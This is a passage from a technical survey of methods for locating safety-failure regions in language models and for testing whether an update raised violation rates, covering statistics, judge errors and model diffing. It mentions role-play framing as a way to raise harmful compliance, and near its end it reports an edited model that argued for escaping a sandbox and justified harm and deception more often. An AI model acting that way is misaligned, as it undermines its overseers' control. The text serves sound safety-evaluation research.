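The aim is to describe each failure by a minimal combination of concepts, one on which the model fails but succeeds when any one concept is removed. If the model succeeds on "dog" but fails on "jumping dog", adding the motion caused the failure. If it already fails on "dog", the description can omit jumping. A minimal description keeps irrelevant details out of a region's name, and an engineer can use it directly to write more prompts of the same kind.

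Skipping the longer combinations also makes the search practical. The full tree had about 7.36 million combinations, and the program tested about 439,000 of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It recorded 247,430 failures, including 162 of the 758 single entities. On SDXL Turbo it recorded 439,942 failures, although only 91 single entities failed. When a model can draw more single entities, the program has more combinations to test, so total failures can rise as the model improves. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the totals, and the warning would apply equally to two versions of a language model.

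The shortcut assumes that adding a concept never makes the task easier. Chen and colleagues mention exceptions, such as "a red strawberry" being easier to draw than "a strawberry", but consider them rare. They may be common in safety. For example, role-play made one Llama model less likely to fulfil harmful requests, but made a Mistral model much more likely to fulfil them (see the previous section).

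Stopping early can also leave the description too broad. Suppose we treat the topics in the invented example as entities and the framings as attributes, and count any rate above 3% as a failure. Harassment has a rate of 3.9%, so the search records "harassment" and stops without checking direct requests separately, which have a rate of only 2.1%. EvalTree's rule would instead continue the search into narrower regions. A search for safety regions could combine the two approaches by starting with the shortest descriptions, then checking whether each part of a failing region also fails.

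### Whether the names can be trusted

A fluent name can still be misleading. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two chatbots and vote for the better one. At one node, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked far above GPT-4. The node was named "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts", but many of its prompts were toxic requests. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the node's prompts, compared with 4.7% across the whole site. When one response was toxic and the other was not, voters at this node preferred the toxic one 87% of the time.

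GPT-4's apparent weakness was therefore a fault in the voting. The region's name hid this because the program names each region after the skill a good response requires, and a good response to a toxic request requires tact. For safety work, the program should instead describe what users ask for and how they ask for it. As this case shows, an unusual region may result from bad labels, so engineers need to read some of the responses before starting a repair.

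Huang and colleagues asked five people with backgrounds in computer science to rate the cluster names on a five-point scale. The names averaged 4.3 for faithfulness to the examples, 4.4 for specificity and 4.5 for usefulness. In another test, the raters saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time. These results suggest that the clusters were coherent and that their names suited the examples shown. Neither test measured whether new questions matching a name would also fail, which an engineer planning a repair needs to know.

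A harder test is whether automatic methods can recover failure patterns that researchers already know about. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, used MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 educational standards. They counted a standard as a failure pattern if the model got at least one problem wrong for every two it got right. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such patterns, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. They added two groups of subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and tried four methods:

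- giving GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they had in common;
- D5, which asks a language model how the failures differ from the successes;
- IntegrAI, which clusters embeddings and refines each description using similar examples from outside the cluster;
- Mapper Graphs, which links overlapping clusters into a network and merges those that contain errors.

Simply showing GPT-4o the failures came close to recovering the known patterns, but IntegrAI did not. When the methods saw only the questions, Mapper Graphs scored highest of the four on MMLU's maths subjects and lowest on its health subjects. Adding the tested model's written reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. A single pattern was no easier to find than five, although the researchers had expected it to be.

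Even a method that found all five known patterns would have left 62% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on MathCAMPS unexplained. Some of those errors may belong to patterns that the standards do not capture, and others may have nothing in common. An engineer should therefore treat a generated name as a hypothesis and check whether held-out prompts that match it have a higher violation rate than those that do not.

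### Learning a region from labelled examples

People can sometimes recognise members of a region more easily than they can describe the region. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to recognise them, using as few human labels as possible. People first label a small set of examples as inside or outside the region, and the program trains a classifier on them. It then finds the unlabelled example the classifier is least certain about, has a person label it, and retrains the classifier.

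The researchers tested this on a collection of online comments used to train toxicity filters. People had already labelled which comments concerned groups such as women or Christians and which had drawn reactions such as "disagree" or "sad". The researchers measured how well a classifier could recover these regions from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of each comment. For "disagree", the best classifier reached an accuracy of 85.8% with 250 labels, or 2% of the 12,504 available. Other successful settings used up to about 10% of the labels, and choosing uncertain examples to label worked better than choosing examples at random.

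The classifier needed only a few hundred labels to learn the identity groups. The reactions were harder, and for some of them the classifier barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about one group of people tend to share vocabulary, while comments that people disagree with may have few words in common. Safety regions probably vary in the same way, with "requests about nerve agents" easier to learn than "requests that gradually become manipulative".

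Accuracy alone can also overstate how well a classifier works. If 14% of the comments belonged to a region, a classifier that answered "no" every time would be 86% accurate without finding any of them. Precision and recall are more informative for rare regions. The labels also described properties of human-written comments, so the experiment is close to safety in subject matter but was not a search for a language model's own violations.

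### How much the regions shift

Learned regions depend on choices that have nothing to do with the model under test, such as the embedding. When Zhang and colleagues switched from Llama's raw internal activity to features that a second network extracted from it, a simple classifier's accuracy on the "disagree" region rose from about 80% to 83%, so some comments must have moved in or out of the predicted region.

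The settings of the clustering algorithm matter more. Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of two HDBSCAN settings. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination, they calculated how often the pair stayed together across all combinations. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the model. The researchers consider this high, but at 55%, two failures that one run puts in the same region would be separated, or left out as noise, in almost half of the others.

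Changing the clustering algorithm can also affect how useful the regions are. Zeng and colleagues used the weaknesses they found to generate training examples for DS-1000, a set of coding problems. The model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9% with the standard tree, but only to 33.4% with a tree built by a different clustering algorithm. On MATH, the two trees gave almost the same result.

When a method uses a model to write its questions, the results can also vary with the choice of that model. Huang and colleagues' program found 6 clusters of failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them.

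The regions may also depend on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. K-means starts from randomly chosen centres, and different centres can lead to different clusters. In EvalTree, a different split near the top would change everything below it. Zeng and colleagues repeated their training experiments with five seeds but do not report how much the tree itself varies.

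An engineer can measure the variation by repeating the search with several seeds and embeddings. It is better to compare the resulting regions by their prompts than by their names, because a language model may describe the same prompts in different words. One measure of overlap is the number of prompts that two regions share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. If two regions of 1,000 prompts each share 600, their overlap is 600/1,400, or 43%. A region that reappears with high overlap in most runs is a better target for repair than one that appears only once.

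### Before and after an update

These methods are hard to use for comparing versions, mainly because regions learned from one version's errors may not suit the other's. If an engineer clusters the old version's violations, a kind of failure that the update introduced will have no cluster of its own. Clustering the new version's violations will capture that failure, but it will make the update look worse than it was.

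Suppose the old and new versions each produce violations on a random 2% of 10,000 prompts, so the underlying violation rate has not changed. Each version has about 200 violations, and only about four prompts cause violations in both. If the engineer clusters the new version's 200 violations and runs the old version on the same prompts, the violation rate seems to have risen from 2% to 100%, because the engineer chose prompts on which the new version had failed. A fair comparison needs a description of the region and a fresh set of prompts that fit it, including those that cause no violation.

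Failures can move between versions. Huang and colleagues ran their search on several generations of GPT and Mistral models. The number of clusters fell from 16 in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 5 in GPT-5.2, and only some clusters had similar counterparts in other generations. One cluster in GPT-5.2 concerned a narrow topic in spectroscopy. However, the program wrote different questions for each model, so a missing cluster may mean that the model had improved or that the program wrote no questions on that topic.

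EvalTree partly avoids the problem, because its tree does not depend on either version's errors. But comparing its lists of weak nodes from before and after the update can still mislead. In the invented example, with the same tree and a tolerated rate of 2%, EvalTree lists only harassment role-play before the update and all three role-play regions after it. Chemistry role-play is new to the list, although it gained only 5 violations. Harassment role-play, which was already listed, gained 61, more than half of the total increase.

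A better procedure is to learn regions from the prompts alone, or from the violations of both versions combined, and write descriptions that do not mention either version. The developer can then run both versions on held-out prompts that fit each description and compare the violation rates. A search for high violation rates may still miss a region whose rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, because both rates are low. Finding such a region requires searching for differences in the violation rate between the two versions.

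## Comparing a region's violation rate before and after an update

To find out whether a region got worse, a developer should run the same prompts on both versions, because a harder second sample would look like a regression. Only flips can then change the region's rate. The flips in the invented example are:

| Region | Prompts | New violations | Fixed violations | Change in points (95% interval) | p |
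|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harassment, role-play | 1,000 | 70 | 9 | +6.1 (4.4 to 7.8) | < 0.0001 |
| Self-harm, role-play | 1,000 | 48 | 8 | +4.0 (2.6 to 5.4) | < 0.0001 |
| Chemistry, role-play | 500 | 12 | 7 | +1.0 (−0.7 to 2.7) | 0.36 |
| Harassment, direct | 3,000 | 18 | 15 | +0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 0.73 |
| Self-harm, direct | 2,000 | 9 | 7 | +0.1 (−0.3 to 0.5) | 0.80 |
| Chemistry, direct | 2,500 | 8 | 9 | 0.0 (−0.4 to 0.3) | 1.00 |

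The 95% interval is a range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well. The p-value is the probability of getting flips at least this lopsided if the region's true violation rate had stayed the same.

### McNemar's test

The p-values come from a test that McNemar published in 1947. Let a be the probability that a prompt from the region becomes a new violation, and b the probability that it becomes a fixed one. Prompts that cause a violation both times add equally to both rates, so the rate changes by a − b. If the rate has not changed, a equals b, and each flip is equally likely to go either way. The number of new violations then behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, with one toss per flip. For N new and F fixed violations, let n = N + F and let m be the larger of N and F. The exact two-sided p-value is

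p = 2 × Σ C(n,i) / 2^n, summed over i from m to n,

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. For a region of k prompts, an approximate 95% interval for the change is

(N − F)/k ± 1.96 × √(N + F − (N − F)²/k) / k.

Violations in chemistry role-play rose from 15 to 20, but the increase could be due to chance. The region has 19 flips, of which 12 are new violations, and 19 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly 36% of the time (p = 0.36). The result doesn't show that the region stayed the same either, since the true rate could have fallen slightly or nearly doubled.

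Using the same prompts for both versions also reduces noise. In direct harassment, 45 prompts caused violations in both versions, so they cancel out when the rates are compared. The developer would need about 3.7 times as many prompts per version to get an equally narrow interval from two separate samples. Using the same prompts helps less when few violations persist. In harassment role-play, only 21 prompts caused violations in both versions, and separate samples would need to be about 1.5 times as large.

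### Running the old version twice

Some prompts flip between violation and non-violation even when the model has not changed. A developer can measure this noise by running the old version a second time and counting the flips between its two runs.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, used this control in tests of safety failures. They studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of a word) through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Using fewer experts makes a model faster. The researchers compared nine models with and without this change on 472 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content, judged the responses. These are the results for Qwen1.5-MoE when it used three experts per token instead of four, on three sets of prompts made from the same requests:

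| Prompts | Comparison with the original run | Violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) | New / fixed | p |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Set 1 | Fewer experts | 7.6% → 7.6% | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) | 14 / 14 | 1.0 |
| Set 1 | Original again | 7.6% → 7.4% | −0.2 | 4 / 5 | 1.0 |
| Set 2 | Fewer experts | 46.6% → 65.0% | +18.4 (14.4 to 22.7) | 101 / 14 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Set 2 | Original again | 46.6% → 46.2% | −0.4 | 9 / 11 | 0.82 |
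| Set 3 | Fewer experts | 79.9% → 86.7% | +6.8 (3.2 to 10.2) | 53 / 21 | 0.0003 |
| Set 3 | Original again | 79.9% → 80.3% | +0.4 | 17 / 15 | 0.86 |

On set 2, using fewer experts flipped 115 verdicts, nearly all of them towards violations. Rerunning the original model flipped 20, split almost evenly between flips towards and away from violations. The original model's two runs differed even though it always chose the most likely next token, because GPUs process requests in batches and the rounding errors vary with the batch.

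On set 1, the violation rate did not change, yet 28 verdicts flipped, compared with 9 in the rerun. The researchers found that chance was very unlikely to explain the extra flips (p = 0.00002). McNemar's test cannot detect this change because it measures only whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other. An engineer should therefore also compare the total number of flips with the number in a rerun. The 14 new violations may need repair even though 14 others disappeared.

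Across seven of the models, the researchers made 84 comparisons between the original and a rerun. Four had p-values below 0.05, close to the 4.2 expected by chance. The largest net change was 2.75 points, so a 2-point rise after an update may not be due to the update if the region is of similar size and has similarly high violation rates.

One rerun may not be enough. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, four reruns on one prompt set all had violation rates 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than the first run's, so the first run's rate was unusually high. Using four experts instead of six seemed to lower the rate by 0.6 points compared with that run, but raised it by 1.2 points compared with the average of all five runs.

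### Keeping everything else the same

The comparison works only if the update is the sole difference between the runs. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of changing only the date in the system prompt. Moving the date by one day altered the text of the final answer on a median of 62% of the questions, and some answers switched between correct and incorrect. A developer who runs the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday should therefore use the same date in both system prompts.

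The testing software has to stay the same too. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, fixed a bug in the code that scored a video model. Accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 of the 506 test results changed, five for the worse and six for the better. If the bug fix had come out with a new model, those changes would have looked like effects of the update.

A judge's scores also vary between runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had an old Mistral model score the same items twice, and the two runs differed by 38% on which items belonged in the top 30%, compared with 2.7% for the newer version. Having the judge label some responses twice measures this noise. Repeating this over time can also reveal a change at the provider. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regular test requests showed within hours that the provider had restricted access to one of the judges.

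### Several responses per prompt

With only one response per version, a prompt whose chance of a violation rises from 10% to 40% often won't flip, while a prompt whose chance stays at 50% will flip half the time.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared the accuracy, rather than the safety, of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 by asking each model 2,000 exam questions ten times each. He divided each question's change in accuracy by an estimate of the measurement error and called the change reliable if the result exceeded 1.96. He then compared these results with a single run of each version in which the model always chose the most likely next token. The single runs missed 42% of the 425 reliable changes, and 25% of the 329 questions that flipped between right and wrong in those runs had not reliably changed.

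However, Cacioli's criterion is lenient for questions of medium difficulty because it uses one error estimate for all questions, including the many that the models always got right or always got wrong. For the Llama pair, a difference of two correct answers in ten counted as reliable. Two identical models that each answer a question correctly half the time would differ by two or more in about half of all comparisons, so some of the "missed" changes are probably noise. The experiment still supports collecting several responses, but the 42% is not a dependable error rate for single-run tests.

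With several responses per prompt, the developer can calculate the change in each prompt's fraction of violations and average these changes across the region. A similar test then replaces McNemar's, whose formula no longer applies. For each prompt, a program randomly swaps the old and new results or leaves them alone. It then recalculates the average across the region, and repeats the whole process many times. If few of these shuffled averages are as far from zero as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The swaps must keep all the responses to a prompt together, because ten responses to one prompt are less informative than one response to each of ten prompts.

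### How many prompts a region needs

Rare violations require large samples. Suppose that an update doubles a region's violation rate from 1% to 2%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If each version gets its own independent sample, the number of prompts per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

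Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. The result is about 2,300 prompts per region, so a benchmark with 45 categories would need over 100,000.

Testing both versions on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed if old violations tend to persist. If half of them persist, the developer needs about 1,600 prompts, and if all of them do, about 800. A larger share of prompts flipped in chemistry role-play than in either case, so detecting a true rise of one point there would take about 3,000 prompts, six times as many as the region has.

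A developer who can't run that many prompts can test broader regions first. The role-play prompts together have 130 new violations and 24 fixed ones, which is overwhelming evidence of a rise. Chemistry role-play is part of that region, but its own 500 prompts are too few to show whether its violation rate also rose.

Failing to detect a rise doesn't show that none occurred. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treated a change as practically zero only if its whole 90% interval lay within 3 percentage points of zero. That margin may be reasonable when nearly half of all responses are violations. Under that rule, however, chemistry role-play would count as unchanged, even though its interval includes a rise from 3% to 5.4%. Rare violations need a much smaller margin, and showing that a region is unchanged then takes even more prompts.

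### Testing many regions

If a developer tests 300 regions at the 5% level and the update changed none of their violation rates, about 15 will still appear to have changed. There are two common ways to correct for this.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 21 tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/21, the next with 0.05/20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms and controls the false discovery rate instead. For m tests and a target rate q, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most q × k/m, and reports the k regions with the smallest p-values. With 300 regions and a target of 10%, it would report at least ten regions if the tenth smallest p-value were at most 0.0033. On average, at most about one in ten reported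 regions would be a false discovery.

In the SafeStart results, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues planned 21 main tests, covering seven models and three prompt sets, and 11 had p-values below 0.05. Ten of these remain significant under Holm's method. The eleventh smallest p-value, 0.018, is above Holm's limit of 0.0045 but below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.026 for a 5% false discovery rate. An engineer looking for regions to investigate can reasonably accept that eleventh result, since a false lead wastes only some time. A company announcing that an update made a particular region unsafe should use Holm's method, which is stricter.

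Overlapping regions complicate this because their results are not independent. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under some common kinds of dependence, and a stricter version covers the rest. Both versions limit false alarms, but they do not measure how accurately a comparison by category locates a change.

### Why the worst-looking region looks too bad

When we choose a region because its violation rate rose, the measured rise tends to overstate the true one. Suppose there are 100 regions, each with 500 prompts and as much noise as chemistry role-play, and the update raises the violation rate in each by one percentage point. Chance will make some measured rises larger than one point and others smaller, and the largest will be about 3.2 points on average.

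Reporting only significant results has a similar effect. With 19 flips among 500 prompts, the exact p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least 15 are new violations, which means a measured rise of at least 2.2 points. If the true rise is one point, every significant result with these counts will be at least twice the true rise.

Measuring the change again on held-out prompts removes this bias. If a region only looked bad by chance, its rise will usually shrink or disappear. This check is essential when an algorithm used the verdicts to find the region, because an ordinary p-value does not account for all the boundaries the algorithm tried.

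The rise doesn't always shrink on new requests. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found a significant rise in three of their seven main models on one prompt set, then tested those three on 889 new requests. The rises were 18.4, 6.6 and 9.5 points on the original set and 21.4, 5.8 and 10.3 points on the new requests. These effects were large compared with the noise, so choosing the models with significant rises did little to exaggerate them. The researchers had also fixed their analysis before generating any responses to the new requests, so they couldn't choose a more favourable one afterwards.

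### Partial pooling of small regions

Partial pooling reduces the exaggeration in small regions by moving each region's estimate towards the average. A simple version calculates

estimate = w × (region's own change) + (1 − w) × (average change), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the region's own change, a measure of its noise, and τ is how much the true changes typically differ between regions. The developer estimates τ from how much more the observed changes vary between regions than noise alone would explain. A region with many prompts has a small s, so its estimate stays close to its own data.

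Suppose τ is 2 points and the average change is 1.1 points, the figure from the invented example. Harassment role-play has a measured rise of 6.1 points from 1,000 prompts, and its estimate falls only to 5.3. A region of 50 prompts with three new violations and none fixed has a measured rise of 6.0 points, but its estimate falls to 2.4. An engineer ranking regions by the raw figures would treat the two as about equally urgent.

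Pooling can hide a severe failure confined to a small region. It works best when the regions are broadly similar, so it makes more sense to move a small role-play region's estimated rate towards the average for role-play than towards the average for all prompts. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked whether their nine models were similar and concluded that no common effect described them. About 91% of the variation in the models' results was beyond what sampling error would explain. Some models became less safe with fewer experts and others became safer, so an average would describe few of them well. When a small region contains something dangerous, collecting more prompts from it is better than relying on a pooled estimate.

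### When the judge is wrong

The calculations so far treat every label as correct. Suppose instead that a judge catches 90% of violations, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses. If the true violation rate is θ, the judge will report

p = 0.90 × θ + 0.01 × (1 − θ).

A true doubling from 1% to 2% then appears as a rise from 1.9% to 2.8%, a relative increase less than half as large. Many of the reported violations are false alarms, which add noise. With independent samples, the developer would need about 4,500 prompts per version, instead of 2,300, to detect the change.

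A sensitivity of 90% is realistic for clear-cut cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 moderation systems on unambiguous examples, and the best caught 93% to 96% of the harmful ones. A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic for harder cases. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 human-labelled responses, half of them safe, and the judges wrongly flagged 10% to 22% of the safe ones. One of the judges, LLaMA Guard, caught 96% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones. At those error rates, a rise in the true violation rate from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 12.8% to 13.7%, and detecting it would take more than 25,000 prompts per version.

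A judge's error rates can hide part of a real rise even if they stay the same, but the greater risk is that the update changes the model's style, which changes those error rates. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses in different styles. When it rewrote them as stories, people gave every response the same label as before, but LLaMA Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. A judge from the HarmBench benchmark raised fewer false alarms but missed 36% of the unsafe responses, up from 12%. The test used only 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

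This matters for role-play, where the responses may well read like stories. Suppose 30 of 1,000 role-play responses are violations both before and after an update, but a change in style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The judge will flag about 19 more responses after the update, although the model is no less safe. A different judge might miss more violations in the new style, which could hide a real rise.

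*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. On average the judges were only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model, the type of attack and the kind of harm. The test was unusually hard because it included only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The judges would do better on a normal mixture of responses, most of which are plain refusals. But new violations are also flagged responses, so the result is a good reason to have people check them.

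In *SafeStart*, the rises were smaller with human labels than with Llama Guard 3's. On the second prompt set, Llama Guard 3's labels showed a rise of 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE. Human labels showed a rise of 13.6 points when only clearly harmful responses counted as violations, and 17.0 when partial compliance also counted. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rise was 6.6 points with Llama Guard 3's labels, and 2.5 or 4.7 with human labels under the same two definitions. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as a violation, and a developer needs to decide that before making the comparison.

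### Correcting for the judge's errors

A sample of responses with human labels can provide estimates of the judge's sensitivity, s, and false-alarm rate, f. Solving the earlier equation for the true violation rate gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which was originally a method for medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. In the example, (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%, which is the true rate.

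The corrected rate is uncertain because s and f come from a limited sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. The interval is written for accuracy, but it also works for violations if "correct" is replaced with "violation" throughout. When violations are rare, nearly all the uncertainty the judge adds comes from its false-alarm rate. In the example, 500 human labels of safe responses would still leave the corrected 2% uncertain by about one percentage point either way, which is as large as the rise being measured.

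Lee and colleagues also recommend dividing the human labels unevenly between safe and violating responses to make the interval as narrow as possible. With the error rates above and a violation rate of 2%, this means labelling about 16 safe responses for every violation. They suggest choosing the ratio from a small pilot of perhaps ten responses of each kind. For rare violations the pilot has to be larger, because ten safe responses would usually contain no false alarms.

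If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the false-alarm rate cancels, and the true change is the reported change divided by s − f. In the example, the reported rise of 0.89 points becomes 0.89/0.89, or one point. Labeling responses from only one version and reusing its error rates for the other assumes that the rates are the same.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this can fail. In his comparison of two models' answers to exam questions, one judge's s − f on biology was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where zero is no better than guessing. In one case, sharing the error rates between models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In his simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference in the error rates made the corrected comparison less accurate than the uncorrected one. Two versions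 of one model are probably more alike than the two models he tested, but an update that changes the model's style could cause the same problem.

The developer therefore needs human labels for both versions, ideally for each region. Even 500 labels per region and version would total 6,000 in the invented example. Starting with the two regions where the rise is clear requires fewer labels. Their 135 flips involve 270 responses, which people would ideally label without knowing which version produced them. This would remove flips caused by the judge's errors, but it would not find violations that the judge missed. To find those, people can label a random sample of the responses that the judge passed from each version, starting with the role-play regions, where a change of style is most likely to have caused errors in its judgments.

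## Finding regions from the difference between two models

Comparing violation rates region by region can find the region that got worse only if that region is already on the list. A developer can also start by collecting the prompts on which the two versions behave differently and then look for a description that fits them.

### Rules fitted to disagreement

An early form of this idea compares classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, present DeltaXplainer, which compares two classifiers that each give a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to approve a loan. Every input is a row of numbers, such as the applicant's age and salary. The program works in four steps:

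1. Combine the training data of the two classifiers.
2. Run both classifiers on every row, and label the row 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree.
3. Train a decision tree to predict that label. The tree divides the rows by a series of tests, such as whether the salary is above a certain amount.
4. Turn each branch that predicts disagreement into a rule, merging repeated tests of the same feature into one range.

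According to Rida and colleagues, a good set has few rules, each of which is short, covers many rows and overlaps little with the others. The rules should also cover most of the disagreements and little else. These aims conflict, and the user balances them by setting the minimum number of rows in each final group. For locating a regression, a rule that covers more prompts is better only if the model also got worse on the additional prompts.

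In one test, the researchers shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in part of a synthetic set of loan applications and trained a second classifier on the altered data. DeltaXplainer produced four rules, each covering 1% to 2% of the rows. All four applied only to salaries above about 170,800 but differed in their ranges of age and education.

Small, scattered changes were harder to describe. On data from an electricity market, the program found an average of seven or eight rules after an abrupt shift, and these covered 82% of the disagreements. When the researchers added slight noise instead, it found an average of two rules, which covered 25% of the disagreements. Letting the tree grow without limit raised the coverage to 39% but required about 62 rules.

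The method would fail on the invented example, where only 220 of the 10,000 prompts flip. Even in harassment role-play, the region with the most flips, 921 of the 1,000 prompts keep the same verdict. A tree that predicts the most common outcome in each region would predict "no flip" everywhere, so it would produce no rules. It would also treat new and fixed violations alike.

Both problems disappear if each new violation scores +1, each fixed violation −1 and every other prompt 0, and the tree predicts the average score. A region's average then equals the change in its violation rate. In the example, dividing the prompts by framing gives averages of 4.2 percentage points for role-play and 0.05 for direct requests, while dividing them by topic gives between 0.1 and 1.6, so the tree would divide by framing first. A tree built from the prompts alone, like EvalTree's, might have started with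 topic.

Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, use a similar score to find changes in accuracy. They calculate how much the model's error on each example changed between versions, then group examples that have similar meanings and similar changes in error. A person names each group and labels a few examples to check that the name fits. The researchers studied updates to six commercial services, three for tagging images and three for answering questions, and found over 100 groups on which performance had changed significantly. In 63 cases, performance on a group got worse even though the update had improved the service overall. For example, Google's image tagger became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at tagging people in black-and-white photographs.

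### Model diffing with a language model

Model diffing is an automatic search for systematic differences in behaviour between two models. It often works from the text of the responses, so it can find changes that nobody thought to score. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a method with six main steps:

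1. Group the prompts into contexts, using ready-made categories or clusters of embeddings.
2. Have both models answer the same prompts under the same settings.
3. Show GPT-5 about 20 responses from each model in one context, and ask it to describe how their content differs. Its description is a hypothesis.
4. Test the hypothesis on held-out prompts. A second language model, the checker, reads the hypothesis and one prompt with its response. Without knowing which model wrote the response, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the response fits the description of the original model. It does this 80 to 400 times per hypothesis.
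5. Confirm the hypotheses whose scores separate the two models better than chance, with a false discovery rate of 5%.
6. Merge duplicates. Hypotheses that lead to similar scores on the same responses form a group, and one strong, typical member represents it. GPT-5 also summarises the themes that recur across hypotheses.

The researchers measure the separation by the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model scores higher than a random one from the altered model, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They calculate the AUC both in the context that produced the hypothesis and in other contexts. A large gap suggests a local change. For one altered model, for example, GPT-5 generated the hypothesis that biographies of entertainers had turned into stories about political figures. Its AUC was 0.88 in its own context but 0.56 elsewhere.

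### Tests on planted and real changes

Pope and colleagues first created a known difference by instructing a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like someone with a particular trait, such as narcissism or an interest in music. They then compared the copy with the original model. They tested 36 of these personas four times each, using prompts written for the other 35 to look for each one. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the persona. This standard is lenient because a single success in 35 contexts meets it. On average, 65% of the contexts revealed the persona.

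The rate varied widely between personas. A desire to influence the world appeared in 88% of the contexts, but opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to express it. Support for gun rights appeared in 46%, mainly when the prompts touched on related issues. These changes were also large, with an average AUC of 0.94, whereas a typical safety regression affects far fewer responses.

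The researchers then examined three real changes:

- Reasoning distillation trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.
- Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by altering its weights directly.
- Unlearning trained Llama 2 7B to forget Harry Potter.

The experiments used three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements about personality, values and goals; BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences; and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The confirmed counts are averages over three runs.

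| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Confirmed | AUC, own context | AUC, other contexts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Reasoning distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Knowledge editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
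| Knowledge editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | – | – |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Knowledge editing had the strangest side effects. The edited model often brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, perhaps because one of the ten edits gave Tirana, Albania's capital, as the city where a man was living when he died. The model was also somewhat more likely to justify harm and deception. A standard test that checks only whether the model answers "yes" or "no" to each Persona statement had shown almost no change. However, the safety-related differences were weak. On prompts about escaping a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, the edited model argued for escape more often, but the AUC was only 0.58.

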